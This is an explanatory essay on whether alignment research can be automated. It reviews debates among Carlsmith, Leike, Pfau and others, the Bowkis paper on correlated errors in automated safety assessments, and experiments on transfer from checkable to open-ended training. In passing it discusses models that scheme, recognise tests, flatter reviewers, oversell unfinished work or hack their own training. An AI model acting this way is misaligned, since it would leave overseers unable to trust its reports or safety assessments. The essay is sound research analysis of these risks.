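Carlsmith expects some research to be much easier to check than the rest, and sorts it by how people judge it.

He calls the easiest sort of research to check "number-go-up", because people only need to see whether a score improved. A lot of capabilities research is like this. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts internet text, change something and measure again. Alignment researchers can do the same with how often a model flatters its users, for example.

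In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well run, whether the explanation fits other data, and what the explanation predicts. These questions are fuzzy, but he thinks people have answered them fairly well in physics and biology, where experiments keep correcting the theories and mathematics gives a further check. He thinks much alignment research is similar. He cites Betley and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models trained on insecure code become notably misaligned. Researchers can test an explanation of this result by training another model. In some ways they are better placed than biologists, because they can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

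Conceptual research is research that people can't settle by experiment or proof, at least when they need to decide, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, but he also includes overall strategy, arguments that a system is safe, and work on threats that nobody can yet test for. The category depends on how people can judge a result, so Carlsmith wouldn't include Einstein's theory of relativity, which was a great conceptual advance but made predictions that astronomers could test. Research can also change category. Deceptive AI was once a matter for theory, but researchers now run experiments on it.

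Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record in conceptual research, because disagreements there last much longer than in the sciences. Leike is also less hopeful about this kind of research. In an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, he said he was not sure checking philosophy is always easier than producing it. He could imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that people would find very hard to refute.

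Of the four alignment tasks, tuning a method against a benchmark is clearly "number-go-up" research. Carlsmith thinks combining the evidence for an overall safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, and designing an honesty test falls between the two.

Wentworth thinks doubts about what a test measures are common in normal science too. He found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how long certain chemical signals in the brain take to be reabsorbed. He suspects the lower figure came from researchers who measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells and assumed it was being reabsorbed, when most of it had drifted away. If so, repeating the experiment would give 1 millisecond every time, and the mistake would go unnoticed until someone asked what the experiment measures.

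Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests this, other experiments can probably test it, so people could reward an AI for suggestions that pass such tests. Wentworth granted that this might work for a highly capable AI, because it would find whatever testable insights there were. He doubted that it would work for the AI the plan calls for, which has roughly human ability and a realistic amount of training. People can usually confirm a conceptual mistake that such a model reports in a paper, but if it reports that the paper is fine, they can't confirm that nothing was missed. Wentworth had already seen models give flattering reviews of his own work that overlooked confusions in it.

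Carlsmith responded that capabilities researchers face this problem too. If they ask a model for a better design, they can test what it suggests but can't know what it failed to suggest. Companies therefore have a strong reason to solve the problem. Wentworth roughly agreed that, without scheming, the two cases are alike. But an omission can have very different consequences in each. If a model overlooks a better design, some computing power is wasted, and people can still use the design it found. If a model overlooks the one reason to distrust a safety assessment, its conclusion can be wrong even when everything else in its review is correct.

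### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a research output directly and judging the process that produced it. To find out whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, you could work through its claims, or you could ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but those qualities are good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, so they count for less when the suspect is much cleverer.

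When researchers accept a colleague's idea, they often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They know much less about what an AI was trying to do, particularly one trained to win reviewers' approval, so they may need to read its work more closely than the same work from a person. This difference weakens Leike's argument from how ideas spread.

Judging an AI's process largely means predicting how the AI will generalize. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. If they train a model on level 1 and it also does well on level 2, they have some evidence that it will do well on level 3. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. A scheming model could make both kinds of evidence misleading, because it could do honest work wherever people can grade it and behave differently elsewhere. Even without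 scheming, generalizing from level 2 to level 3 may differ from generalizing from level 1 to level 2.

Leike wanted to avoid depending on this sort of inference. He wrote in 2022 that relying mainly on generalization means "flying blind", since people might not learn that it had failed until too late. He preferred to have AI assistants help people judge the work itself. Carlsmith would use both approaches, and rely more on the process as the output gets harder to judge.

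He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people can judge it better, and then using it to improve how they judge the rest. The automated researchers would run many experiments on methods of judging. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help those people catch the errors. For predictions, they could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next.

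This is a sensible order of work, and it doesn't require anyone to solve the conceptual problems before starting. But each experiment needs a known answer, or at least an agreed one. A method that helps people find planted errors may not help with an error that everybody shares, and whether a model is scheming is more like an unsettled question in physics than a recent result in string theory. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run for conceptual research. He is only cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without making major conceptual advances themselves.

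He also describes a more worrying way automation could arrive. Developers might keep training models on tasks with clear scores until the models are generally capable enough to do well on tasks without them. This would be generalization from checkable to fuzzy work, but it might happen only in much more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme. By then, people would also have less time left and more reason to distrust the models' help.

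### When nobody can safely observe the outcome

In many fields, people find out whether fuzzy work was good by waiting for its results. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of a document about company culture, which is hard to grade, but if it helps the company, profits will eventually rise. Similarly, a research idea for improving capabilities can be judged by whether it raises benchmark scores.

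Griffin, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some of the most important outcomes in alignment are unsafe to observe. Medicine has a mild version of this problem. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test of it, but it may kill them, while an experiment in a petri dish is safe and may say little about patients. In alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a possibly misaligned superintelligence and see whether a catastrophe follows. The safe substitutes, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may be poor ones. Capabilities researchers have a range of tests in between, and even the risky ones mostly risk money and lawsuits. (The improved AI may still be dangerous. Griffin's point is about the danger of the test.)

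The argument applies most strongly to the overall safety assessment and to methods for systems much more capable than any people can safely test. For Griffin, the central question is whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

In reply to Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argued that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, and later perhaps the world's production of chips and electricity, while alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. People can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but may not be able to after a failure of alignment. Dai concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research, and that society could reduce the resulting risk only by slowing capabilities research. Carlsmith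 basically agreed.

Revenue is a poor guide to day-to-day research, though, because it arrives months after a decision and has many causes. Capabilities researchers therefore also rely on substitute measures, which may get slower, since testing whether a model can do a month's work could take about as long as the model needs to do it. In some areas, this makes capabilities research closer to safety research in how hard it is to check, but a difference remains. Disappointed customers will eventually reveal that a capabilities benchmark is misleading, whereas the first clear sign that a safety measure is misleading about scheming may be the harm it was supposed to prevent.

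### How much a small remainder matters

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike observes that his team spends little of its time on decisions that require taste. This suggests that people could keep making those decisions and leave the engineering to models, a plan that doesn't depend on AI becoming good at fuzzy work.

The gain in speed is easy to calculate. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 95 of them instantly. The other 5 still take 5 hours, so the team can finish 20 projects in the time that one took before. In general, if a fraction p of the time disappears, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − p). Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI does its part only ten times faster than people, the gain is much smaller, because that part now takes p/10 of the original time:

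| Share of the time that AI takes over | Hours left for people, out of 100 | Speed-up if AI's part is instant | Speed-up if AI's part is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Leike told Filan that automation could multiply research output by up to 1,000, but he based this on the share of tasks automated. The limit depends on the share of time those tasks took. If AI does 99 out of 100 tasks but the last one used to take a tenth of the week, output can increase at most tenfold.

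An informal poll at Anthropic from around November 2025 suggests that AI can write nearly all of the code for research without doing nearly all of the work. Claude was by then writing almost all of the research code, yet alignment managers said they would give up only 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. At 25%, three people with the tools are worth four without them, so the tools multiply output by about 1.33. The poll recorded managers' opinions and did not measure output, and the models have improved a great deal since.

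Automation also creates new work for people, who have to check the results. Leike's figures for NeurIPS are 12 hours of review for 1,000 hours of writing. At that ratio, review alone would limit the speed-up to about 83 times. If careful checking took a tenth as long as the research, the limit would be 10 times. Carlsmith suggests that people could review the work while the AI continues, and step in only when they find a problem. The AI would then not have to wait for review, but it could build on a mistake until someone noticed it.

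The calculation so far assumes that every hour of work is equally useful once done, which is false if the work left to people determines whether the rest was worth doing. Suppose half of a team's projects are sound, meaning that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. The team then automates 95% of the work and finishes 20 times as many projects. If half are still sound, it produces 20 times as much useful research. But suppose the new projects are less well chosen, and only one in 40 is sound. For every project the team used to finish, it now finishes 20, of which 20/40 = 0.5 are sound, the same number as before. It also has 39 unsound results for each sound one, and no easy way to tell them apart.

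In 2022 Leike wrote that choosing projects better could probably make alignment research much more effective even if AI did none of the engineering, and that this choice was the part he would least like to entrust to models. That is a good reason for people to keep choosing the projects. A 20-fold speed-up would be very valuable if their choices stayed as good as they are now, but the choices might get worse, because researchers develop taste partly by reading transcripts and watching experiments fail, and they are handing that work over to AI. Faster experiments might also improve their choices by showing sooner which ideas don't work, but only when experiments can test those ideas.

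If people's taste does become the bottleneck, Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the findings afterwards. Filtering works well when the filter is accurate or good ideas are common. Suppose 10 findings in 1,000 matter, and a filter keeps 9 of those 10 but also lets through 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Of the roughly 59 findings that remain, 9 matter, or 15%, so someone still needs the taste to pick them out.

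He also suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication would remove results that came from luck or a coding mistake. It wouldn't help with a test that measures the wrong thing, because the test would give the same wrong answer each time, like the experiment that keeps finding 1 millisecond.

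## The argument that automated research could wrongly declare a model safe

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that systematic errors in automated alignment research could lead a developer to release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming. They also set aside the case where the agents find no way to align the next model, because people would then know the agents had failed.

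### The premises

The argument is about a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them study Agent 1. If the overall safety assessment is good enough, they deploy Agent 1 and use it to study Agent 2. The hope is that if each step is small, every agent will be capable enough to do the research its successor requires, all the way up to superintelligence.

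A good assessment has to show a low probability of scheming and be calibrated. If a developer assessed many models and put the probability at 1% each time, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. An overconfident assessment can let through a scheming model, which may then help to assess the next one. The assumption that the agents are not scheming would then no longer hold.

The reasoning has four steps:

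1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, so researchers have to use proxies.
2. Someone has to judge what the proxies show about the model, and how much all the evidence is worth together. Both are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, so the research will contain systematic errors.
3. Reviewers remove the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
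4. In most sciences later work would expose these errors, but in alignment a developer may act on a wrong assessment before that happens.

The proxies include honesty tests, measurements of a model's internals, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have some flaw. Researchers use them in place of the direct test, which is unsafe to run, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out. This step of the argument is hard to dispute for a superintelligence but much weaker for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues themselves think misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often write out their intentions or deceive people clumsily.

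The paper uses an example from the history of science to argue that human judgement can be systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often this happens or whether alignment researchers are making such a mistake now.

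For the conclusion to follow, the errors must also make models look *safer* than they are. An error in the other direction would only delay a release. Most of the paper's reasons explain why errors go uncorrected, not why they would understate risk. But uncorrected errors plausibly tend to understate it, because people who get a high risk estimate keep investigating and may find the mistake. They have less reason to keep looking after a low estimate has led them to release the model.

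The last step of the argument depends on how well a field can correct its mistakes. Physicists can usually test a hypothesis, so their mistakes tend to get found. Psychologists find testing harder, and their field has corrected itself less reliably. Alignment researchers can learn from mistakes that show up in experiments on weak models, but they can't count on learning from one that shows up only when a powerful model is in use. The argument would be much weaker if the first scheming models to pass the safety checks were too weak to do much harm, because people could then catch them and correct the methods.

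### Why reviewers might miss more

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to find.

Training can make an agent's mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. An agent trained on human feedback learns to produce research that looks right to its judges. Suppose an agent makes coding errors and chooses poor comparisons equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the coding errors but only 10% of the poor comparisons. Training then penalizes coding errors nine times as often. Eventually they become rare, and most of the remaining mistakes are poor comparisons. The work may contain fewer errors overall, but reviewers catch a much smaller share of them. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but reviews don't directly adjust their brains the way training adjusts a model.

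Agents also make mistakes that people would not. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer who checks file names will easily catch this. But models can also recognize who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might recognize a test from clues that no reviewer would check.

Agents resemble one another more than people do. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from the same data. Agents trained against the same reward model will also pick up its flaws. If one copy would miss an error in a paper, a hundred copies reviewing it may all miss that error too.

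Agents can write far more papers than people can, which means more errors in total and less time to review each paper. The papers can also depend on one another in more ways, some of them hard to spot.

Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow however carefully they review them, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that a model learned from vast amounts of data. This problem would arise mostly in the later stages of the plan, whereas the others could arise as soon as agents do a large share of the research.

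Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI-generated research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. They are right to be cautious, because they give reasons for this claim but no measurements. Current models oversell unfinished work, but people still catch many such errors fairly easily.

Another danger arises if agents design the measures of alignment as well as trying to improve the scores. A flawed measure affects every project that uses it as a target, so it can do wider damage than a flaw in a single paper.

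### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one agent, each giving some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But they might all rely on the same unproven theory, such as the persona selection model, which holds roughly that a model behaves like one of the characters it learned from its training text. The risk is then much higher than it looks.

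The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to show how large the effect can be. Suppose people initially think the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper reports one test. A model that is not scheming always passes, while a scheming model passes one time in three, so each pass favors "not scheming" by 3 to 1. If the tests are independent, the chance that a scheming model passes all ten is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. After ten passes, people would therefore put the chance that the model is scheming at about 1 in 59,000.

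Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every time, and the tests reveal nothing. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is now

0.8 × (1/59,049) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.20001.

A model that is not scheming is still certain to pass all ten. The combined evidence therefore favors "not scheming" by 1 to 0.20001, or about 5 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 1 in 6. That chance is nearly 10,000 times as high as before, although the results are the same.

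The answer is about 1 in 6, rather than 1 in 10 (half of 20%), because the ten passes are also evidence about the assumption. Every model passes if the assumption is false, but almost no scheming model passes if it is true. The ten passes therefore raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to about 33%, and the answer is half of that.

More papers of the same kind barely help:

| Number of papers, all reporting a pass | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
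|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 16.7% |
| 100 | practically zero | 16.7% |

A single paper that did not rely on the assumption would add more evidence than another ninety that did. If it also favored "not scheming" by 3 to 1, the combined odds would rise from 5 to 1 to 15 to 1, and the chance of scheming would fall to 1 in 16. Checking the assumption could help even more. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the original ten papers would favor "not scheming" by about 50 to 1.

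In practice, people may not know that the papers share an assumption, let alone how likely it is to be false. Comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal the connection. For example, if you toss two coins, knowing how one landed doesn't help you predict how the other landed or whether they match, but knowing any two of these facts lets you work out the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training on purpose (gradient hacking), every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

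People could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, though someone would still have to know which connections to draw.

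The same arithmetic applies to protections against a dangerous model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the popular idea of combining several imperfect safety techniques so that one works when another fails. They point out that this is less effective the more the techniques fail under the same conditions.

In the public discussion of the paper, a reader gave a real example from finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model fitted its data, but the models failed together when prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have caught this, because nobody inside the system had a reason to question the framing of the problem.

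### The exchange between Pfau and Leike

Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, raised several of these worries with Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that correlated errors are a more serious obstacle than any shortfall in models' average research taste. People trust science, he wrote, because independent groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, rather than because each scientist has excellent judgement. If one model or a few similar ones do most of the research, the field loses this protection.

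Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about. But he expects a period in which AI does more and more of the work while people still evaluate the important results. When people find that the models share an error, they can change the instructions to "prompt around" it. This should work for errors that people notice, but it doesn't address the main concern in the paper, which is errors that go undetected.

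Pfau next argued that judgement calls occur throughout research. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns seem interesting enough to report. People can't separate these decisions out for checking, because there are too many and they are mixed in with everything else. Leike replied that most of them arguably don't matter much, but he conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.

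Leike is probably right about most decisions taken one at a time. The danger is a small decision that agents make the same way in every project. For instance, if agents always plot a model's average behavior, each plot would be reasonable, but people might never see the one conversation in a thousand where the model does something alarming.

They also disagreed about what happens as models improve. Pfau thinks human examples currently keep models' judgement roughly in line with ours, since people have written plenty of clear explanations and well-organized code. He expects there to be fewer such examples as models go beyond what people can do, so training will rely more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide. Leike answered that an automated researcher of human ability doesn't need to go far beyond human examples, and that developers can collect data from alignment researchers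 at work. He would leave the problem of how to go much further to the automated researcher.

Pfau then said he was more worried about models becoming too good in ways people can't understand. New doctoral students mostly follow recent work and do the next calculation. Experienced researchers have a taste for what will be useful, which they acquire by seeing a lot of research and find hard to put into words. An agent might do many papers' worth of research in a week, so it could quickly develop its own taste. People would then have to either let the agent direct the research by a taste they can't understand or give up much of the speed they wanted from automation.

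People already defer to senior scientists whose hunches they can't follow, because those hunches have proved right before. They could trust an agent in the same way if its choices kept leading to results they could check. But this record would come from the checkable part of alignment research and may be a poor guide to the agent's judgment in the rest.

### Objections

One critic in the paper's public discussion thought the paper put too much emphasis on the risk of overconfidence. The critic argued that people know AI-generated research contains mistakes and will give it less weight, so millions of AI papers might move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, and people would stay close to what they believed before. Someone who replied agreed that the difficulty of knowing how much to trust AI research was probably a core issue. They had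 tried to build software that lists each project's assumptions and lets people rerun it with one click, but had not yet found a version worth using.

Discounting each paper makes a confident mistake less likely, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose cautious readers treat each of the ten papers as favoring "not scheming" by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The combined odds are then 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, which happens to be close to the correct figure of 5 to 1. If the agents write a hundred papers, the same readers arrive at 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million to 1, when the correct figure is still 5 to 1. Readers need to limit how much all the papers can show together, and setting that limit requires thinking about what the papers have in common.

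Another reader, who tests robots and other physical AI systems, thought that people can supervise more of the work than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field measure how many of the relevant situations they have tried and whether the system behaved acceptably in them, and they have methods for finding situations they missed. The reader accepted that this does not help to combine correlated evidence or show whether a proxy is related to alignment. It would make the hard problem smaller, with most of what remains in cases where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it. But this does not address the central case, because the paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, while the model they are assessing may well be.

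Developers could also automate only the tasks that don't depend on human judgement. Anthropic cites the paper's argument as one reason for testing its automated researchers on failures that have public benchmarks. Benchmark scores determine whether a method worked, so fallible reviewers don't have to judge it while the agents work. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports on those trials, acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in use.

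Another objection is that the paper describes the wrong kind of research. Some people hope that AI will work out a whole theory of alignment, not just run safety tests on its successor. A theory could leave people with fewer separate pieces of evidence to weigh, and a program can check its proofs. But a proof applies to a real model only if the model fits the proof's definitions, and someone has to judge whether it does.

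Two of the paper's authors evidently don't regard its argument as a reason to give up on automation, since they are trying a version of this approach. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Pfau were among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate alignment research heavily. It will use both theory and experiments, so a false result would have to pass two different kinds of check. Resolution doesn't expect certainty from its proofs, since they will concern simplified cases. It also isn't confident that automation will work in time, and cites the paper in explaining why. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million for this work, with the other $52 million depending on hiring and the need for computing power.

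### Would human-led research do better?

Human researchers also lack a measurable goal and share assumptions with one another. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". If they are right, the human research that agents would replace may already lack much of the diversity that Pfau values in science.

The answer also depends on what developers would do without automation. If they waited until human researchers had enough evidence, a slower human-led program might well be safer. If they released the model on schedule, they would be relying on a human assessment based on much less evidence instead of a flawed automated one. The paper gives reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI research than in equivalent human research, but it doesn't compare these two outcomes.

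*Automation collapse*, an earlier essay from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that AI could speed up alignment research but still leave people with the work of showing that the resulting methods are safe. If AI writes a new alignment method and people check it only by running experiments, they still need an argument that the experiments would reveal a failure. Making that argument is about as hard as it would be for a method that people had written. They could avoid this by checking the AI's reasoning as well as its results, but that requires strong models and may be hard to do.

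The essay therefore recommends asking whether a less automated design would be enough. For example, people could train an attacker whose only task is to rewrite situations until the model misbehaves, instead of letting an agent invent elaborate traps. AI would still do most of the labor, but people would design the structure and could analyze it more easily. This won't always be possible, and the attacker might miss a trap that a freer agent would have found.

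### What would test the premises

The goal of a calibrated, low-risk assessment is a choice, so no experiment could refute it. Researchers need proxies mostly because the direct test is dangerous. This need would matter less if they could read a model's aims from its internals, and they can try such methods on models in which they have planted a hidden aim. Success would be encouraging, though aims that arise on their own may look different.

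Researchers could test whether human judgement is systematically flawed by giving experts the evidence from a finished project, without its outcome, and checking whether their mistakes tend in the same direction. If the mistakes were random, the task would be fuzzy but not hard to supervise in the paper's sense.

Reviewers could test whether agents' errors are harder to catch than people's by examining papers by both on the same questions, without knowing who wrote which. Bowkis and colleagues also propose a test like Carlsmith's, in which an agent plants errors in a set of papers, but planted errors may differ from the unintentional ones that remain after training has removed the obvious ones.

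The claim about correlation may be the easiest to test now. Several agents and several human teams could work separately on questions whose answers only the organizers know. The organizers would then count how often two of them gave the same wrong answer. If agents from different companies did this no more often than human teams, using a mixture of models would restore much of the protection that Pfau fears losing. If they did it much more often, extra agents would add little, like the extra papers in the table.

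The premise about iteration is the hardest to test. Developers can check which problems their assessments of earlier models missed, how those problems were discovered and how much harm they did first. This record would be useful, but it would come from models too weak to do the kind of harm the premise concerns.

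## Training experiments: do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

Some developers hope that they won't need a check for every task, because what a model learns on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained this hope in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He drew an analogy to early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly working out the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices and continuing it.

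Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He expects models to generalize more as the range of tasks broadens, and said they already generalize substantially from tasks people can verify to tasks people can't. He had a little doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If he is wrong, he expects models to do every checkable task and much of the rest, but not all of it. Alignment researchers would then need to know whether judging a model's safety was among the tasks models couldn't do.

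Models already write well, but Bowkis and colleagues consider this weak evidence for Amodei's claim, since developers can train models on writing directly. To resolve this disagreement, researchers have to train copies of one model on different tasks and compare them, because developers trained the released models on both checkable and open-ended tasks.

### Separating the task from the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside compared training on conversation with training on mathematics. They noticed that earlier comparisons had changed both the prompts and the kind of reward. If the model trained on conversation did better at conversation, either change could be the reason.

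They therefore varied the two separately. The prompts came from three pools of 5,000:

- Math: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions with known answers from many fields, mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history.
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

For the math and web prompts, the reward came either from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole reply without seeing the known answer. Chat prompts have no known answer, so only the reward model could score them. The runs were otherwise nearly identical. Each used the same algorithm, went through its prompts 15 times, and took about three hours on eight chips.

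Most runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Yin and colleagues tested the trained models on mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). For the open-ended requests, a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each reply with one from a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often the judge preferred the new reply, corrected for length. Arena-Hard uses a similar measure but gives clear wins more weight.

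| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
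| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training made little difference on mathematics and code. The chat-trained model was trained without known answers, and only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet it gained 7.6 points on MATH500, compared with 8.2 for the model trained on mathematics with an answer check. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already identify some correct reasoning. On the hardest competition problems, the model trained with the answer check did slightly better than the chat-trained model, with 14.3% correct against 11.7%.

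Performance on open-ended requests depended on both the training prompts and the reward. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval with web prompts but only 4.4 with math prompts, probably because replies to a competition problem differ in little besides the answer. With the reward model, the score rose further as the prompts became more open-ended. Training on chat helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but math training helped with chat much less than chat training did.

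Amodei's claim depends on transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, which was the weaker direction. Some transfer occurred even in that direction. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain from training on mathematics alone.

The skill that carried over may simply have been finishing a reply, though. On Arena-Hard, the starting model hit the length limit in 25.6% of its replies. After training on mathematics with an answer check, it did so in 3.2%. That change will win a model more comparisons even if its replies improve in no other way.

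Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training on mathematics with an answer check raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat with scores from the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. The small gains from mathematics suggest that much of the first model's gain came from learning to behave like an assistant. But the Llama model's MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points, so there was less improvement in mathematics to carry over.

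### Would a broader set of checkable tasks help?

Yin and colleagues' results include a small test of Amodei's argument about breadth. When they kept an automatic check but replaced the math prompts with the broader web prompts, the AlpacaEval score rose from 29.9 to 35.1 and the Arena-Hard score from 64.2 to 65.9. They also tested General-Reasoner, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields, 46 times as many as they used. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

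Longer training did not help much either. The model trained on mathematics with an answer check scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval a third of the way through training and 29.9 at the end. The web-trained model was still improving in the last third, from 31.2 to 35.1, but the chat-trained model rose from 45.1 to 61.2 over the same period.

These results count against the idea that adding more checkable questions will soon produce good open-ended replies. They are weaker evidence about what large developers do, because all the web questions have answers that a program can compare with a reference, and none requires hours of work. Amodei could also reply that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 questions is like GPT-1, which did not generalize well either.

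Yin and colleagues found the same result when they used a model twice the size, smaller reward models or a different judge, and when they corrected for the length and formatting of replies. But they tested only single replies, without the extended reasoning that current models do before they answer, and did not study long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

The training may also have mostly brought out an ability the model already had. Just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and another 4,000 added only 2.8 points. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, and more likely led it to use what it had learned in pretraining. If months of reinforcement learning at a large company build new skills, those skills might carry over differently.

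### Reinforcement learning and imitation

How well mathematics training carries over also depends on the method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models and found that for most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The gains carried over consistently better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

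To test the difference directly, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning with an answer check.

| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
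| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognizing invented facts (HalluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

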